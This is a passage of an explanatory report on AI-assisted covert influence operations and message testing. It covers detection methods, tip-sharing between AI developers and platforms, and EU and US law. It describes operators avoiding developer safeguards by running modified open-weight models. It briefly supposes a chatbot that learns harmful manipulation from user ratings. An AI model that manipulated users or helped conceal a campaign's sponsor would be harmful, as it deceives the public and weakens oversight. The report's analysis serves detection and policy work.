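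Looking at groups of accounts helps a lot. Among groups of 20 unconnected people who post about the same subject in the same hour, the detector will flag five or more people in only about one group in 400, if its errors are independent. But a platform that checked 100,000 such groups would still find about 260 with that many flags by chance. The errors may also not be independent, since people discussing the same subject often use the same stock phrases. Investigators therefore also need other kinds of evidence, such as the accounts' creation dates.

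*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* argues against concentrating on individual bots, because they make up only a small part of astroturfing (centrally coordinated campaigns whose participants pretend to be independent citizens). Patterns of coordination can reveal human participants too.

Timing also makes covert tests difficult to detect. *Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media* (2017) described a system for distinguishing promoted topics from ones that spread naturally. The system was 75% accurate early on and more than 95% accurate after a topic had started trending. A small message test may never reach the stage at which this kind of detection works best.

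### Finding small AI campaigns

Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, combined weak signals to look for small campaigns written by AI. The study, published in the journal PLOS ONE in November, had three main steps:

1. A GPT model wrote artificial messages, which Grimme mixed into streams of real posts.
2. Grimme compared several methods of recognising the artificial messages. The best used RoBERTa, a language model that researchers can train to classify text.
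3. Grimme then combined the results for individual messages by time, user and topic, to find clusters that might belong to one campaign.

The method recovered clear patterns from the artificial campaigns. It also detected increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in real posts from the 2024 US presidential election.

The first result is stronger evidence that the method works, because Grimme knew which messages were artificial. Nobody has a complete list of the election posts that AI wrote, so the second result depends on the detector identifying them correctly. More AI-written text doesn't necessarily mean more covert campaigning, since ordinary users and open campaigns use AI as well.

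Even a perfect version of this method would find campaigns rather than message tests.

Researchers often have to build artificial campaigns because they can't get enough real data. In *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues attribute the lack of standard datasets to platforms' strict limits on sharing data. A platform could test a detector on networks it had already removed, but outside researchers rarely can.

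### What companies gain by sharing

OpenAI helped Anthropic find the Kenyan operation by telling it about repeat offenders on its platform. Anthropic then investigated suspected coordinated activity in Kenya and found the account behind the batches of 50 posts. It removed the account and built detection around the operator's behaviour.

Anthropic found no sign that the operation reached real people and put it in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale. The operator probably had little useful audience feedback to lose, so although the tip may have prevented later learning, the case doesn't show that it interrupted a successful test.

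Tips can also go from platforms to AI developers. OpenAI began investigating the Russian operation "No Bell" after a lead from Meta. The operation's Facebook Pages posed as African news outlets, but a few of the Pages listed administrators in Russia or Ukraine. OpenAI could see the user's prompts, including the manager's instructions in Russian, so the two companies together had much better evidence than either had alone.

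Outside researchers can also help expose operations. Anthropic found the Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. In another Russian case, from August 2026, OpenAI started with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a website of copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia.

Operators often use several companies' products, which makes sharing information between companies and platforms more valuable. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a returning Russian operation that used other companies' AI tools to make videos. Investigators might need one company's drafts, another's videos and a platform's viewing figures to recognise that such an operator is testing messages.

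Some of the institutions that could bring this evidence together have become weaker. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the US government has dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) says that platforms have backed away from their election integrity policies. Platforms still do some enforcement, though. Jackson and Hendrix also mention that X removed a network of 200,000 accounts.

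### When no AI developer sees the prompts

An AI developer can't monitor an open-weight model that someone else runs. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that the Russian operation Storm-1516, also called CopyCop, runs its own modified models. Investigators identified two versions of Meta's Llama 3 that it probably uses to write articles. A developer's safeguards against persuasion and propaganda are little help in such cases, because the developer can't refuse a request or ban an account.

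The network still left public traces. Recorded Future linked at least 200 new websites to it between January and September 2025, using evidence such as shared servers and sites registered in batches. One supposedly exclusive article ended with the model's note about how it had rewritten the text.

But these traces only help to find the network. If its operators gave the model their results and asked for improved versions, nobody else would see that exchange. CopyCop is an important case because its stories regularly get high engagement from real users, which gives its operators audience reactions they could learn from. Many operations that AI developers have caught lacked this.

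### European rules on political advertising

The European Union's regulation on political advertising may directly cover some message tests. Its definition of political advertising includes preparing a message, whether a party does so itself or pays someone else. If a party pays a company to test draft ads, that work could therefore count, although the definition doesn't mention testing. The rules apply wherever the sponsor is, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025).

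The regulation mainly requires openness. Companies that provide political advertising services must keep records of the sponsor and payments for seven years. Each published ad must have a notice that names the sponsor and, where technically feasible, gives the number of views and engagements. If a campaign published several variants, outsiders could compare these figures, but they wouldn't learn which variant changed more minds.

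According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, the EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. A pilot version of a public archive for online political ads followed on 12 October 2026. The archive will identify the wider campaign each ad belongs to, which should make it easier to find related versions of an ad.

Two other provisions could limit testing more directly:

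- **Personal data.** Under the deal described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, advertisers can target online political ads with personal data only if they collected it from the person with consent. This would restrict many microtargeting tests. A random split that used no personal data would be much less affected.
- **Foreign sponsors.** In the last three months before a vote, providers can sell related political advertising services only to EU citizens, resident foreigners who can vote in it, and EU organisations that aren't under foreign control. This limits a foreign operator's paid advertising in the decisive push. It doesn't ban earlier paid tests, though the transparency rules still apply to them.

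Unpaid posts are harder to regulate this way. A platform that hosts a post without payment isn't providing a political advertising service under the regulation. A firm that charges a client to write and post propaganda probably is, but authorities have to identify the firm before they can enforce its legal duties.

The regulation has also reduced lawful advertising. Meta called the regulation's requirements "unworkable" in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) and stopped delivering these ads in the EU on 6 October 2025. Google had announced a similar withdrawal in November 2024. An opinion article in Euronews (2025) argues that the regulation has unintended consequences for think tanks and NGOs as well as politicians.

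These groups can no longer run paid A/B tests of political ads on Facebook in the EU. People can still post about politics there, so the withdrawal does much less to stop an operator with a network of fake accounts. It also means public archives will contain fewer political ads.

### Manipulation law and American rules

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use certain subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even when nobody has bought an ad. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to interpret the ban.

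The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the guidelines do not require a human to intend the deception. A chatbot that learned harmful manipulation from user ratings could therefore break the rule even if its developer only wanted to satisfy users. The guidelines distinguish this from lawful persuasion, which can appeal to reason and emotions but explains the AI system's objectives and how it works.

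Ordinary testing would usually fall outside the ban. The guidelines call personalised advertising "not inherently manipulative", according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the conditions set a high threshold and include highly subjective elements. A regulator would struggle to show significant harm from a test that found one honest ad a point more persuasive than another. A system that used deceptive messages to discourage people from getting medical treatment would fall under the ban much more clearly.

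American law focuses more on who is behind a message. The Federal Election Campaign Act bans foreign nationals from spending money to influence American elections and requires many paid political ads to name their sponsors. But it is poorly suited to covert posts that discuss tariffs or data centres without supporting or opposing a candidate.

California's bot disclosure law also makes it illegal to mislead someone online about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence their vote. An operator could break either law while running a message test, but the violation would be the foreign spending or the deception rather than the testing itself. An American campaign that names itself can generally compare as many ads as it likes.

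### Should the target be testing or concealment?

The main objection to restricting message tests is that they help people do useful work. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* tested AI-written messages with different emotional appeals and stated sources. Charities compare fundraising appeals to raise more money, and political campaigns test ads partly because experienced staff are poor at predicting which ones will persuade. Without tests, these organisations would waste more of their budgets on messages that don't work.

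A rule that caught only harmful tests would also be difficult to write. A developer that blocked every request for 50 versions of a message would have stopped the Kenyan operator's political posts, but also plenty of ordinary marketing. *Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media* notes that most information campaigns are benign.

Targeting concealment may be a better approach. This would let a health agency test anti-smoking messages under its own name but forbid a company to test propaganda through invented citizens. The law firm Wiggin says transparency and consent also help determine whether an AI system is manipulating people or lawfully persuading them.

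Concealment is often essential to an influence operation. The Emirati operation had about 300 fake influencer accounts, and its internal reports called their "independence" its "greatest strategic asset". If the accounts had named their sponsor, they would have lost much of their value.

People sometimes have good reasons to post anonymously, especially when criticising a government that might punish them. A rule of this kind would therefore need to distinguish one person protecting their identity from an organisation pretending to be hundreds of people. It also wouldn't stop a campaign from openly using manipulative messages, or a chatbot from learning to manipulate its users without a hidden sponsor.

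Investigators can usually prove that a covert operation concealed who was behind it more easily than they can prove it tested messages. They can trace a network through shared servers, payment records and foreign administrators, even if they never find out which messages it compared.
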